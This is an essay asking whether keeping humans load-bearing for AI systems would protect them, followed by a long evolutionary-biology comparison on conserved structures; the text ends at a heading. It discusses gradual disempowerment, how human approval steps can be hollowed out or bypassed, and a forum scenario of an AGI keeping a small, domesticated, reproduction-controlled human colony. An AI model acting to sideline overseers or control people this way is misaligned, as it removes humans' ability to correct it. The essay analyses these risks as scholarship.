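# Would making humans load-bearing for AI systems protect them?

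## What would it mean for humans to be load-bearing, and why would anyone want it?

Making humans load-bearing for AI means arranging the economy, the law or the AI systems themselves so that processes run by AI cannot work well without people. The proposal is a response to possible artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. If such systems can run companies, laboratories and armies on their own, people may lose the influence that their usefulness has given them. Supporters hope that if these processes depend on people, people will have to be kept in them and will therefore stay safe, in charge or well off.

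A part of a system is load-bearing if removing it would make the system fail or do much worse. The term comes from building, where removing a load-bearing wall can bring down the floor it supports. A homeowner who wants more space still keeps that wall because it holds up the floor. Its value to him is instrumental, meaning he values it only as a means to something else. Parents, by contrast, value their children terminally, or for their own sake. Supporters of the proposal want people to have instrumental value to AI systems, as insurance in case nobody manages to build systems that value people terminally.

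The wall example also shows the gaps in this insurance. The owner can cut a doorway through the wall or board up its old fireplace, as long as the floor stays up. Once he has paid for a steel beam to hold up the floor instead, he can remove the wall.

### Existence, oversight and welfare

People who hope for this kind of protection have at least three different things in mind, and they often write as though one guaranteed the others. Human existence means that people go on living, in whatever numbers. Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does and to correct or stop it, along with the roles (judge, manager, voter, doctor) through which they do so. Human welfare is how well people's lives go.

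Oversight is the easiest of these to mistake for something weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes meaningful human agency as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have that ability without supervising every action an AI takes, and being assigned to supervise an AI doesn't guarantee that they have it.

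Suppose AI systems run a shipping company, and the law requires a human director to sign every contract above a million dollars. The company needs the director to be alive, but she doesn't have to understand the contracts, and it's better for business if she signs whatever arrives without reading it. Her happiness matters to the company only as far as it keeps her turning up, and the company has no use for the rest of humanity. A developer that trains AI on honest human judgements needs people who think for themselves, but it doesn't need to give any of them the power to halt the training.

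People can also live well without being needed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could live on retirement income from what they own, under a law that humans and AI both accept. They would be comfortable, though no process would depend on their work.

### The worry behind the proposal

Two arguments from 2025 did much to make human usefulness look like a safety question. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors, makes one of them. David Duvenaud, a coauthor and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The argument runs roughly as follows.

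1. States, economies and cultures have served people largely because they needed people's labour and participation. Duvenaud says that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth.
2. AI offers a substitute for people in almost every function, from labour and decision making to art and companionship.
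3. Competition forces the substitution even on those who would rather keep people. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that lets a human hold the scalpel looks reckless.
4. The old need then stops pulling institutions towards people. Investors find that universities give a poor return. A government can stay rich and well armed without educating its citizens or sharing power with them, and one that does share power may fall behind its rivals.
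5. People lose the means of steering their institutions, without any coup and without any AI that disobeys its operators.

The argument makes a similar claim about culture, though Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called this the hardest part to understand. Groups whose norms did them enough harm used to weaken or die out, which kept culture roughly in line with human flourishing. Wealth and a single global culture have already reduced this pressure, and machines that produce culture and pass it to one another could reduce it further.

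The fifth step makes the argument unusual among warnings about AI, because the argument is meant to hold even if engineers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their operators intend. Duvenaud concedes that aligned AI is the biggest reason for hope, since everyone would have an excellent adviser, but he doubts that advice would be enough. Many people saw the world wars coming but could not coordinate to stop them, and governments may not let citizens own an AI that is good at organising against the government. In a follow-up post, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, another coauthor lists readers' objections. Some readers expect total wealth to grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Others expect the technology to favour citizens who coordinate over governments that oppress. The coauthor leaves these objections open and asks for someone to work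 out the best version of each.

The second argument, from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), is more about motive. Drago and Laine start by asking why powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people at all. They answer that people bring in taxes or profits, and that people can threaten an actor's hold on power through votes or revolt. Powerful actors therefore get a return on what they spend on schools, roads, courts and staff perks.

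If an AI system could do a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs, Drago and Laine expect that firms would stop hiring at the bottom, then lay people off, starting with junior staff and moving up through management. Firms that held back would lose to those that didn't. Revenue would come to depend on AI and its owners. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries (a group of mostly rich democracies) in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be one sign that the change had begun. Educating or supporting people would then yield neither profit nor tax, so firms and governments that follow their incentives would stop paying for it. People without incomes would also lose their influence as customers, so production could shift to whatever the powerful want for themselves.

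Drago and Laine take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens, though there are notable exceptions. They expect the AI version to be worse, because oil still needs some people to extract it and eventually runs out. In reply to a common objection, they agree that parents will go on wanting human teachers, but argue that this demand won't protect teaching jobs because nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

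Both arguments depend on the same historical claim, that states came to care about their people mainly because they needed them. Drago and Laine attribute this long shift to the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, rising wealth, and incentives. AI would add to the wealth, affect the ideas in ways that are hard to predict, and remove the incentives. If ideas and wealth are enough to keep states caring about their people, the prediction fails. Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but they think incentives prevail in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming and then industry each remade the values of the societies that adopted them.

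### Versions of the proposal

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." If that is right, an obvious remedy is to keep people needed. Drago and Laine make a similar recommendation for the short term, which is to build AI that adds to human abilities rather than replacing them, so that people stay economically relevant.

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat us kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from this remark. Economists, AI researchers and anonymous forum writers have since reached similar ideas separately, and their versions differ in what people would supply to the machines.

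In the most common version, AI systems need people physically or economically. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists what AI systems now get from humans and their institutions, including data, energy, maintenance, evaluation and legal permission. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, values AI that complements human workers because people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power in both politics and the labour market.

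How indispensable would they have to be? Mohseni's model gives a precise answer for an AI that places no value on people. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps when people contribute nothing, so that θ = 0 is full dependence and θ = 1 is full independence. Let *h* be the share of all resources that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI, and let *m* be the share that sustains the human labour and institutions on which the AI relies. A division of resources that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

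θ < 1 − max(*h*, *m*).

If the larger of the two shares is a fifth, such a bargain is possible only if the AI would lose more than a fifth of its productivity without people. An AI that would lose a tenth still benefits from people, but it does better alone than by giving them that fifth. Being load-bearing is thus a matter of degree, and being slightly load-bearing may secure people less than they had to begin with.

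A different version makes a human a required step even if the process would work without one. The requirement could be set by law or built into the AI. John Schulman, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested building it into the AI in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee, the AI would have to get approval from a human who understood the reasons for it, its benefits and its drawbacks. Clicking "OK" would not be enough, and the AI might have to teach the person the background and then quiz them to check that they understood it.

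Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. Companies would push to drop a step that slows them down, and regulators would be pressed to stretch the requirement into job protection. He compared this to New York's subway conductors, who are still there because their union lobbied for them. The *Gradual Disempowerment* follow-up takes a similar view of red tape in general, calling it "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term". Even a rule that survives may protect little, because decades of automation research, summarised in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), found operators deferring to a machine's recommendation over their own correct judgement.

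People might also matter as a source of information. *Amplified Alignment*, a 2026 forum post, imagines an AI that cannot measure its success without human evaluation. The post argues that an AI that understood this would protect the people it depended on, and that a more capable AI would understand it better, so safety would grow with capability. But the post acknowledges that the AI could meet its need with a minimal number of humans in minimal conditions, so it adds a second principle, that the AI must also amplify human capabilities. This second principle is an ordinary attempt to give an AI the right goal, which dependence alone did not supply.

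In the last version, people serve as emergency caretakers for an AI. *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum essay signed "A. Nobody", suggests that a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could knock out an AI's hardware and its repair robots together. Humans would survive and are good at improvising, so an AI might keep some of them as a backup.

In the essay's scenario, the AI would keep as few people as possible, because each extra person uses resources and adds a risk of revolt. It would keep them content so that they would want to repair the source of their comfort, and raise them to find any other life unthinkable. It would also control their reproduction, which the author expects to be the most likely cause of trouble. A. Nobody does not believe in the scenario, writing that AGI "doesn't truly need humans", could probably design something better for every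 task in question, and might consider even a tiny risk of rebellion too high.

A commenter under the essay questioned the same points. Sealed, highly redundant machines might make a better backup than an unpredictable species. People whom the AI had made fully obedient might lose the inventiveness that was the reason for keeping them. If the aim were only to have happy beings, simulated ones might take fewer resources. In reply, A. Nobody agreed with much of this and added that an AI would see trust in humans as a liability, so any people it kept might be better described as domesticated. The commenter then proposed deliberately making humans and AI depend on each other, so that a catastrophic failure on either side would lower the other's chances of survival, but did not show how anyone could hold a more capable system to such a design.

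The caretaker idea also appears in Hreczuch's *What if alignment is not about control but about who reboots*, which argues that an AI may need humans to restart even if it doesn't need them to function, because no other known route back to advanced technology is fast enough. LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, rejected the post as machine-written. The post suggests that the idea is easy to come up with, but it is weak evidence for anything else.

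### Why biology comes into it

Several of these writers use examples from evolution, which rely on a few terms. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common or rarer because their carriers leave more or fewer offspring. Fitness is a carrier's reproductive success, usually compared with that of its rivals. An essential gene is one without which the organism dies under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a bacterium that has lost the gene for making a nutrient dies on food that lacks the nutrient but grows on food that contains it.

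Some biological structures have lasted for hundreds of millions of years, apparently because so much else relies on them. Natural selection preserved them without any concern for them. The proposal would likewise protect humans through their usefulness, even if the process protecting them were indifferent to them, and evolution is the closest thing available to a long record of this kind of protection. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because natural selection cannot plan ahead, while AI developers and AI systems can.

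Species can depend on each other for a very long time without merging, as flowering plants and their pollinators have since the age of the dinosaurs. *Why humans and AI must co-evolve into a single organism*, another forum post, is therefore wrong to assert that the only relationships that lasted are those in which one organism lives inside another and neither can survive alone. Its example is mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food and that descend from free-living bacteria. They are an awkward model for anyone who hopes to stay in charge because, as Mohseni points out, most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, which put the host in control.

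Lo and Zhao observe that natural selection can act on AI models directly, because the models copy themselves through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power. In their model, dependence on humans does not by itself favour AI that helps humans. Helping people puts a line of AI systems at a disadvantage, because its rivals benefit from the same healthier and richer human population without helping. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support, such as restoring systems after a breakdown, towards the systems that helped them. The conditions for helpful behaviour to arise, to last and to be enough for humans to survive are all different.

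### Three tests

Any claim that something is safe because a system depends on it has to pass three tests, whether that thing is a gene, a guild of craftsmen or a human signature.

1. **Is the part needed?** Take it away, under stated conditions, and see whether the system fails or does much worse. A habit or a legal fiction can look like a need until someone tries this.
2. **Can the system bypass or replace it?** In a replacement, a new holder takes over the function and the old holder goes, as when the steel beam carries the floor. A bypass is a change elsewhere that lets the system do without the part, as when an architect redesigns the house so that nothing rests on that wall. A robot technician would replace a human one, and hardware that never needed repair would bypass them both.
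3. **Is the part that the system keeps the part people care about?** The shipping company keeps a signature, and the AI in the caretaker essay keeps a small colony of contented repairers. The colony would satisfy someone who wanted only for the species to survive. It would give nothing to someone who wanted people to have a say.

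## Why do some biological structures stay the same for hundreds of millions of years?

Biologists call a structure or a stretch of DNA conserved if it changes little over long evolutionary time. Organisms never copy their DNA perfectly, so each generation brings new mutations, random changes to the DNA. Over hundreds of millions of years, these mutations would scramble any sequence if nothing removed them. Purifying selection, the form of natural selection that removes harmful mutations, keeps conserved structures and sequences largely unchanged.

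### How much harm is enough?

Harmful mutations don't always die out, because luck also affects who leaves offspring. In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the chance that a new mutation, starting in one individual, eventually spreads to the whole population. Biologists call this outcome fixation. For a haploid population, whose members carry a single copy of each gene, the chance is

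P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Here N is the number of individuals and s is the mutation's effect on fitness, so s = −0.01 means carriers leave 1 per cent fewer offspring on average. A neutral mutation, with no effect on fitness, has a chance of 1/N, the formula's limit as s approaches zero.

With s = −0.01 in a population of 100, the top of the fraction is 1 − e^0.02, or about −0.0202, and the bottom is 1 − e^2, or about −6.39. The harmful mutation therefore has about a 0.003 chance of spreading to the whole population, roughly a third of the 0.01 chance for a neutral mutation. In a population of 10,000, the top stays the same, but the bottom becomes 1 − e^200, or about −7 × 10^86. The chance falls to about 3 × 10^−89, against 0.0001 for a neutral mutation, so the harmful mutation will practically never spread to the whole population.

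Even a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in a thousand has only about a 4 × 10^−12 chance of spreading to the whole of the larger population, some 24 million times lower than a neutral mutation's. Purifying selection can therefore preserve a part that is only slightly useful, if the population is large and stays large. The effect is weaker in small populations, and real populations tend to behave as if they were smaller than their head count, because numbers crash from time to time and some individuals leave far more offspring than others by chance.

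### Parts that much else relies on

The formula doesn't explain why altering some parts does so much more harm than altering others. In the 1970s, the Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl offered an answer with his idea of burden, which is roughly the number of other features that depend on a given feature. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt developed a related idea, generative entrenchment. A part becomes entrenched, or harder to change, as more parts come to rely on it. Wimsatt paid more attention than Riedl to how organisms develop. Each stage of an embryo's growth uses what earlier stages have made, so a change to an early step tends to disturb more of what follows.

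The chance that a change is harmless falls quickly as more things depend on the part. Suppose, for illustration, that changing a part has a one in ten chance of disrupting each thing that depends on it, independently of the rest. If five things depend on the part, 59 per cent of changes disrupt none of them. If fifty do, only about half of one per cent of changes are harmless. The part may be no better at its job in the second case than in the first.

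### Seven neck vertebrae

Almost every mammal has seven neck vertebrae, including the giraffe, whose neck vertebrae are very long. Only sloths and manatees regularly have a different number. The number has held for at least 200 million years, according to *Functional cervicothoracic boundary modified by anatomical shifts in the neck of giraffes*. It varies among birds, reptiles and amphibians, and mammals vary in how many vertebrae they have further down the back.

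Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, though seven isn't obviously better than six or eight. In 1999 the biologist Frietson Galis proposed, in *Why do almost all mammals have seven cervical vertebrae?*, that the number itself hardly matters. The genes that set it also affect much else in the embryo, so a mutation that changes the number usually does damage elsewhere. When one gene has several effects like this, biologists call it pleiotropy.

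Galis, Van Dooren and colleagues (2006), in *Extreme selection in humans against homeotic transformations of cervical vertebrae*, tested this idea in people. The usual human deviation is a neck rib, which forms on the seventh vertebra when that vertebra develops partly or wholly as a chest vertebra. The team examined X-rays of 598 fetuses and infants autopsied at an Amsterdam hospital between 1992 and 1999. At least two people read each X-ray without having seen the autopsy report, and the team excluded images that were unclear or that the readers disagreed about. Neck ribs appeared in 54.8 per cent of the usable cases, compared with 1.1 per cent in the adult survey that found the highest rate.

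The team estimated from these figures that at least 78 per cent of individuals with a neck rib die before birth. The cautious end of each range gives this result. Out of 1,000 recognised pregnancies, about 150 end in death before birth, and if 50.5 per cent of those fetuses have neck ribs, that is 76 fetuses. Of the 850 babies born alive, about 2.5 per cent, or 21, have neck ribs. So 76 of the 97 with neck ribs, or 78 per cent, die before birth. By the end of the first year, an estimated 83 per cent have died, compared with 9 per cent of those without neck ribs.

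The team also looked at the lower end of the rib cage, which differs more among mammals. A missing or stunted twelfth rib was only slightly more common in the dead (5.6 per cent) than in the general population (3.0 per cent). Using the same method, the team estimated that at most 40 per cent of individuals with this variation die before the age of one. Selection thus appears weaker on structures that have changed more during evolution, as the hypothesis predicts.

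A neck rib is very unlikely to kill a fetus by itself. It can press on nerves and arteries, but usually causes trouble only in adults. Neck ribs were most common, at 63.6 per cent, in fetuses and infants with several abnormalities, at least one of them major, such as a missing kidney or a malformed heart. Galis and colleagues explain this by timing. The embryo sets the number of neck vertebrae while its organs are first forming, when the processes that set the head-to-tail, back-to-belly and left-to-right axes all affect one another. In rodents, disturbances at this stage kill more often than earlier or later ones. So how early a feature forms is only a rough guide to how entrenched it is, and the number of interactions matters more.

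One weakness of the mortality estimate is that nobody had good figures for neck ribs in healthy fetuses. *The Epidemiological, Morphological, and Clinical Aspects of the Cervical Ribs in Humans* mentions a claim that all fetuses have neck ribs, which then disappear before birth, and describes a Finnish survey of 199 electively aborted fetuses in which 37.7 per cent had them. If those fetuses were typical, deaths can't account for the low adult figure. Even if every one of the 15 per cent who die before birth had a neck rib, more than a quarter of newborns would still have one. Galis's team had argued against disappearance because normal adult vertebrae show no trace of a fused rib, and because neck ribs were as common in the older cases in their sample as in the younger ones. Given the Finnish figure, 78 per cent is probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

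Other evidence supports the link with malformations. In *Evo-Devo of the Human Vertebral Column* (2012), ten Broek, Bakker and colleagues extended the Amsterdam collection to 1,389 fetuses and infants. The more abnormal the pattern of vertebrae along the spine, the more malformations they found and the more organ systems these affected. They also describe earlier work showing that sloths and manatees, which break the rule, have surprisingly many skeletal defects compared with their close relatives. This suggests that the side effects persist in these animals but that the animals survive them. The researchers suspect that a slow metabolism and an inactive life make the defects less harmful.

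Pugs may be another case of relaxed selection, since which pugs breed depends on people rather than on predators or food shortages. *Congenital and Breed-Associated Vertebral Anomalies in Dogs and Cats* reports neck ribs in 45 of 97 pugs. If this reading is right, the number of neck vertebrae stays at seven only under conditions where the side effects of changing it make animals less likely to survive or breed.

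### The genetic code as a frozen accident

The genetic code is older than the mammalian neck. Cells build proteins from amino acids by reading genes three letters at a time. Each of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, stands for one of the 20 standard amino acids or marks the end of a protein. Nearly all organisms use the same assignments.

In 1968, Francis Crick discussed two possible reasons why the genetic code has stayed the same. One is that each amino acid has some chemical affinity for its codons, so the code could hardly have been different. The other, which he called the frozen accident theory, is that the assignments were at first partly a matter of chance but later became too dangerous to change. He suggested that early organisms made only a few crude proteins and could survive a change in the code. Later organisms made many finely adapted proteins, and giving a codon a new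 meaning would have altered many of them at once. Some of those alterations would almost certainly have been fatal, so the code stopped changing.

The known exceptions mostly fit this account. In vertebrate mitochondria, a codon that usually means "stop" codes for the amino acid tryptophan. Vertebrate mitochondrial DNA has only 13 genes for proteins, compared with roughly 20,000 in the cell nucleus, so changing a codon's meaning in mitochondria could disrupt far fewer proteins. Some yeasts have also reassigned a codon in their main genome, and engineers have altered the genetic code of bacteria by editing genes throughout the genome, so the code can change, but changing it is very hard.

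The "accident" in Crick's phrase is more doubtful. Codons that differ by one letter often stand for chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage from a misreading. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the real code with a million randomly generated ones and found only one that did better on their measure. Selection may therefore have improved the code before it froze.

### Why shared interfaces last

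The genetic code connects thousands of genes to thousands of proteins, and both can change while the code stays the same. The control theorist John Doyle and the physician and biologist Marie Csete have described this pattern in many living systems, which they call layered architectures. In these systems, a small set of shared molecules or rules connects a great variety of parts on one side to a great variety on the other.

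Energy is a good example. Cells break down sugars, fats and proteins by different routes, but much of the energy ends up in one small molecule, ATP, which drives muscle contraction, pumps in the cell membrane and the building of new molecules. Suppose a cell could live on 20 foods and had 200 processes that needed energy. Linking every food directly to every process would take 4,000 mechanisms, but with ATP in between, the cell needs only 220.

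This arrangement makes the suppliers and users of ATP easy to change, but ATP itself very hard to change. A bacterium that acquires an enzyme for a new sugar can benefit at once, without changing any of its energy-using processes, if the enzyme's product feeds into a route that already makes ATP. A bacterium that switched to another energy carrier would need new suppliers and new users at the same moment. Evolution works through small steps, each of which has to leave the organism able to survive, and a cell that had changed only its suppliers couldn't power its existing processes. Every new supplier or user that evolves to work with ATP makes ATP harder to replace.

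Doyle and Csete call such interfaces "constraints that deconstrain" because the fixed middle lets the parts on either side vary. Because those parts can vary, the interface does little to protect any individual supplier or user. A species can lose the enzymes for one food and live on another while the role of ATP stays the same. Sharing an interface also exposes cells to viruses, which can reproduce in a cell only because its machinery reads their genes as it reads its own.

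### Does conserved mean indispensable?

Researchers have tested whether a structure's long survival means that the organism cannot do without it, using some of the most conserved DNA known.

In 2004, researchers comparing the human, mouse and rat genomes found 481 stretches of at least 200 DNA letters that were identical in all three, although the human and rodent lines separated about 80 million years ago (reviewed in Snetkova, Pennacchio and colleagues, 2022, *Perfect and imperfect views of ultraconserved sequences*). Most of this ultraconserved DNA doesn't code for protein. Much of it seems to consist of enhancers, sequences that help switch on a gene in particular tissues at particular times, mostly during embryonic development.

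In genetic data from thousands of people, very rare variants are about as frequent in ultraconserved DNA as elsewhere in the genome, so a low mutation rate doesn't explain why these stretches stay the same. Common variants are scarce there, which suggests that purifying selection removes mutations before they can spread.

In *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007) bred four lines of mice, each with one of the sequences deleted. They picked four sequences, between 222 and 731 letters long, that gave them the best chance of seeing damage. All four worked as enhancers in mouse embryos and lay near genes whose loss or alteration does serious harm. Male mice without one of those genes, *Arx*, die shortly after birth.

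The mice were born in the expected numbers and had litters of normal size. Their weight was normal up to ten weeks. The team tracked the survival of 16 animals per line, and none died within 25 weeks. Sixteen blood tests found only a few small differences. The team also examined the brain, eyes, kidneys, teeth and sexual organs, which damage to the neighbouring genes is known to affect, and found no clear abnormalities. Two of roughly a hundred mice in one line had a single kidney, compared with none of 30 normal littermates, but this could have been chance. The geneticist Diane Dickel later told Scientific American that "those mice should have been dead" in *"Dark Matter" DNA Influences Brain Development*.

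Ahituv and colleagues concluded that extreme conservation need not reflect a function required for survival. They cautioned that other enhancers might have covered for the missing ones, and that defects might show only outside the laboratory or over many generations.

Dickel and her colleagues deleted four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*, singly and in pairs, to test whether one was compensating for another (*Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development*, 2018). The mice were again viable and fertile, but nearly all the lines had abnormalities of the brain or of growth. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018) summarises these abnormalities: some lines weighed up to 15 per cent less than normal during development, some mice had 62 per cent fewer nerve cells of one type, and in others the hippocampus, a part of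 the brain needed for memory, had formed abnormally.

Enhancers with overlapping activity backed each other up only in some cases. Deleting both members of one pair did more harm than deleting either alone, but deleting both members of the other pair did about as much harm as deleting just one. By the time Snetkova and colleagues published their 2022 review, researchers had deleted eight ultraconserved enhancers one at a time. All eight lines of mice lived and bred, though four had defects that could plausibly matter in the wild. No experiment had directly shown that losing an ultraconserved enhancer reduces survival or fertility.

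The deletion could still reduce fitness. By Kimura's formula, selection in a large population can act on a loss of 0.1 per cent of offspring. To detect an effect of that size, a researcher might count what share of pups in a cross inherit the deletion. If the share is near a half, bringing the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) down to 0.1 percentage points takes about 250,000 pups. A sequence can therefore be strongly conserved in nature even if animals without it are viable and fertile in a laboratory.

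The defects help to explain why the enhancers last, but not why they stay identical letter for letter. Berkeley Lab's *The Paradox of Ultraconserved Enhancers* (2021) acknowledges this gap in the lab's own results. Ordinary enhancers usually keep working after small changes to their sequence. Perhaps ultraconserved ones fail if even a single letter changes.

Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation*. They made 74 altered versions of 23 ultraconserved enhancers, changing 2, 5 or 20 per cent of the ultraconserved letters in each version and 1,547 letters in all. They attached each version to a reporter gene, which stains the tissues where the enhancer is active, and compared the stain in mouse embryos with the pattern from the original enhancer. The people scoring the embryos didn't know which version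 they were looking at.

For 19 of the 23 enhancers, at least one altered version worked normally. Ten had a version that still worked with 5 per cent of its letters changed. Only four of the 74 versions became active in new places or more reliably active in the usual ones, so the risk of switching genes on in the wrong places is unlikely to be the main explanation either. When the team retested nine of the 5 per cent versions three days later in development, five were still normal and four had lost some activity.

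These figures slightly overstate how robust the enhancers are, because an enhancer counted as robust if a single altered version worked, even if others failed. The choice of which letters to change clearly mattered. The team replaced one enhancer near *Arx* in living mice with two altered versions, each in separate mice and each with 5 per cent of the ultraconserved letters changed. Mice with the first version had a normal density of a certain type of nerve cell, but mice with the second had a density 21 per cent above normal. The staining test could also miss small changes in activity, and it covered only one or two stages of development.

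The 2022 review suggests that several pressures add up, with different DNA letters mattering in different tissues, at different stages or for functions nobody has yet identified. Fedorova, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) still describe the functions of these sequences as poorly understood in *Ultraconserved Elements Mark Genes Involved in Multilayered Regulation and Human Development*. Conservation is good evidence that changes to a sequence have, on the whole, put their carriers at a disadvantage, but it doesn't reliably show how large that disadvantage was. The deletion experiments show that it can fall far short of death.

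### Parts that last without being useful

A part can even become necessary without ever having improved anything. One way this happens is called constructive neutral evolution. Suppose a protein does its job alone, and a second protein happens to stick to it without helping or hindering. The first protein then acquires a mutation that would make it unstable alone, but the second protein holds it in shape. Selection doesn't remove the mutation, because it does no harm while the second protein is there. The first protein now can't work without the second, and the cell uses two proteins for a job that one used to do. More mutations of this kind can follow, and going back would require undoing all of them.

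UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) describes evidence that this happens on a large scale. A team led by Georg Hochberg and Joseph Thornton at the University of Chicago studied steroid hormone receptors, proteins through which cells respond to hormones such as oestrogen. Some of these receptors have worked in pairs for about 450 million years. The researchers inferred the sequences of ancient receptors by comparing those of living species, made the proteins in the laboratory and found that they worked just as well unpaired.

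Pairing lasted because of how proteins behave in water. A protein normally folds with its hydrophobic amino acids, which repel water, on the inside. If a mutation puts one on the surface, the protein may misfold or clump together, and purifying selection removes the mutation. When two proteins pair up, the surfaces where they touch are hidden from water, so hydrophobic amino acids can collect there without doing harm. Without selection against them, random mutation produces more of them than an exposed surface can tolerate. Hochberg says that the proteins "gradually became addicted to their interaction". After enough hydrophobic amino acids have built up, separating the pair would expose a sticky surface, so selection starts to remove any mutation that breaks the pair apart.

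The researchers call this the hydrophobic ratchet. They also examined a database covering hundreds of families of paired or grouped proteins, and most had contact surfaces too hydrophobic for the proteins to do well apart. Some of those groupings surely have a use, as Hochberg points out, and the ratchet makes those harder to lose as well. The evidence that pairing is useless in the receptors comes from laboratory tests, which could miss a small benefit just as the first tests on mice missed the brain defects. But the ratchet would work even if pairing were useful, as long as the contact surface stays out of the water for long enough.

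A deletion experiment can't show whether pairing was useful all along or the receptors merely came to depend on it, because in both cases they become less stable when they can't pair. The dependence isn't always permanent. In one branch of the receptor family, the protein has an extra tail that folds over the old contact surface and shields it from water. Those receptors no longer pair in the old way, but they now need the tail.

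## When does evolution discard a structure, and can it discard an essential one?

Purifying selection preserves a structure only while organisms that lose it leave fewer offspring. Suppose conditions change so that losing it does no harm. If the structure uses a lot of energy or gets in the way, mutants without it leave more offspring, and selection removes it. If keeping it has almost no disadvantage, mutations that damage it are neutral, so selection doesn't remove them and they build up by chance.

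Kimura's formula shows how much the burden of maintaining a useless part matters. Suppose a mutation destroys the part and gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring because they no longer have to maintain it. In a haploid population of 10,000, the mutation has about a 0.02 chance of spreading to everyone, nearly 200 times the chance of a neutral mutation. In a population of 100, its chance is only a little more than twice that of a neutral mutation. A useless part can therefore last a long time if maintaining it barely reduces the number of offspring.

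### Eyes in dark caves

The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, has eyes in rivers but has lost them in caves, though the two forms can still interbreed. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much energy the eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use. According to Milius in Science News, the team kept eyes and brains alive outside the body by flushing them with artificial blood, and calculated their energy use from the oxygen they took up. Vision accounted for 15 per cent of the resting energy budget of a one-gram fish but 5 per cent of that of an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

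A young fish would save a good deal of energy by going blind, but that doesn't establish the saving as the cause of the blindness. William Jeffery, who studies the same species at the University of Maryland, told Milius that he would have expected sight to use more energy if saving energy were a key reason for its loss. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, point out that cavefish embryos still start to build eyes, which later degenerate, so any saving probably comes from not maintaining an adult eye. It is also unclear how hungry the fish are. Charles Breder, who observed them in their caves, doubted that food was short, though darkness makes even plentiful food harder to find.

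Some blind electric fish cast further doubt on the energy explanation. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a cave species that produces stronger electric fields, on average, than its relatives on the surface. Generating such fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, which suggests that these fish have enough to eat and that their eyes disappeared through neutral mutation. The inference is suggestive at best, since an animal that uses a lot of energy on a useful sense could still benefit from losing a useless one.

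Cavefish might also have lost their eyes as a side effect of improvements in other traits. The gene *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos than in surface-fish embryos. Raising its activity in surface fish makes the eyes degenerate and increases the number of taste buds. Fish from some caves also swim towards vibrations, which helps them catch prey in the dark, and two regions of the genome that affect this behaviour also affect eye size. Culver and colleagues caution that separate genes lying close together could produce the same pattern.

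Chance alone may have had enough time to do the job. They give a formula for the probability that a neutral mutation has disabled a particular gene throughout a population after *t* generations:

P = 1 − (4Nv + 1)e^(−vt).

Here N is the effective population size, about 200 by one estimate for a well-studied cave, and v is the rate at which mutations destroy the gene, about one in 100,000 per generation. The most thorough study of the fish's history estimates that the cave and surface populations split 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which makes P between 80 and 85 per cent. Another study dates the split to only 20,000 years ago, which at two generations a year would make P about 32 per cent. Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation both contributed, and complain that most researchers have tested for only one of them.

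The genes for vision have lasted much better than the eyes. In *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, Policarpo, Fumey and colleagues (2020) looked for mutations that would stop a gene from working. They found one broken gene among 85 vision genes in a blind Mexican cavefish, and 19 among 76 in *Lucifuga dentata*, a blind Cuban species that has probably lived in caves for longer. Sixteen of the 19 had one such mutation and three had two. That distribution fits best if at least 60 of the 76 genes were free to decay, which means that most of the intact ones had survived by luck. None of the 36 daily-clock genes examined in *L. dentata* were broken, so some genes connected with light are probably still useful in the dark.

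### A vitamin that food supplied

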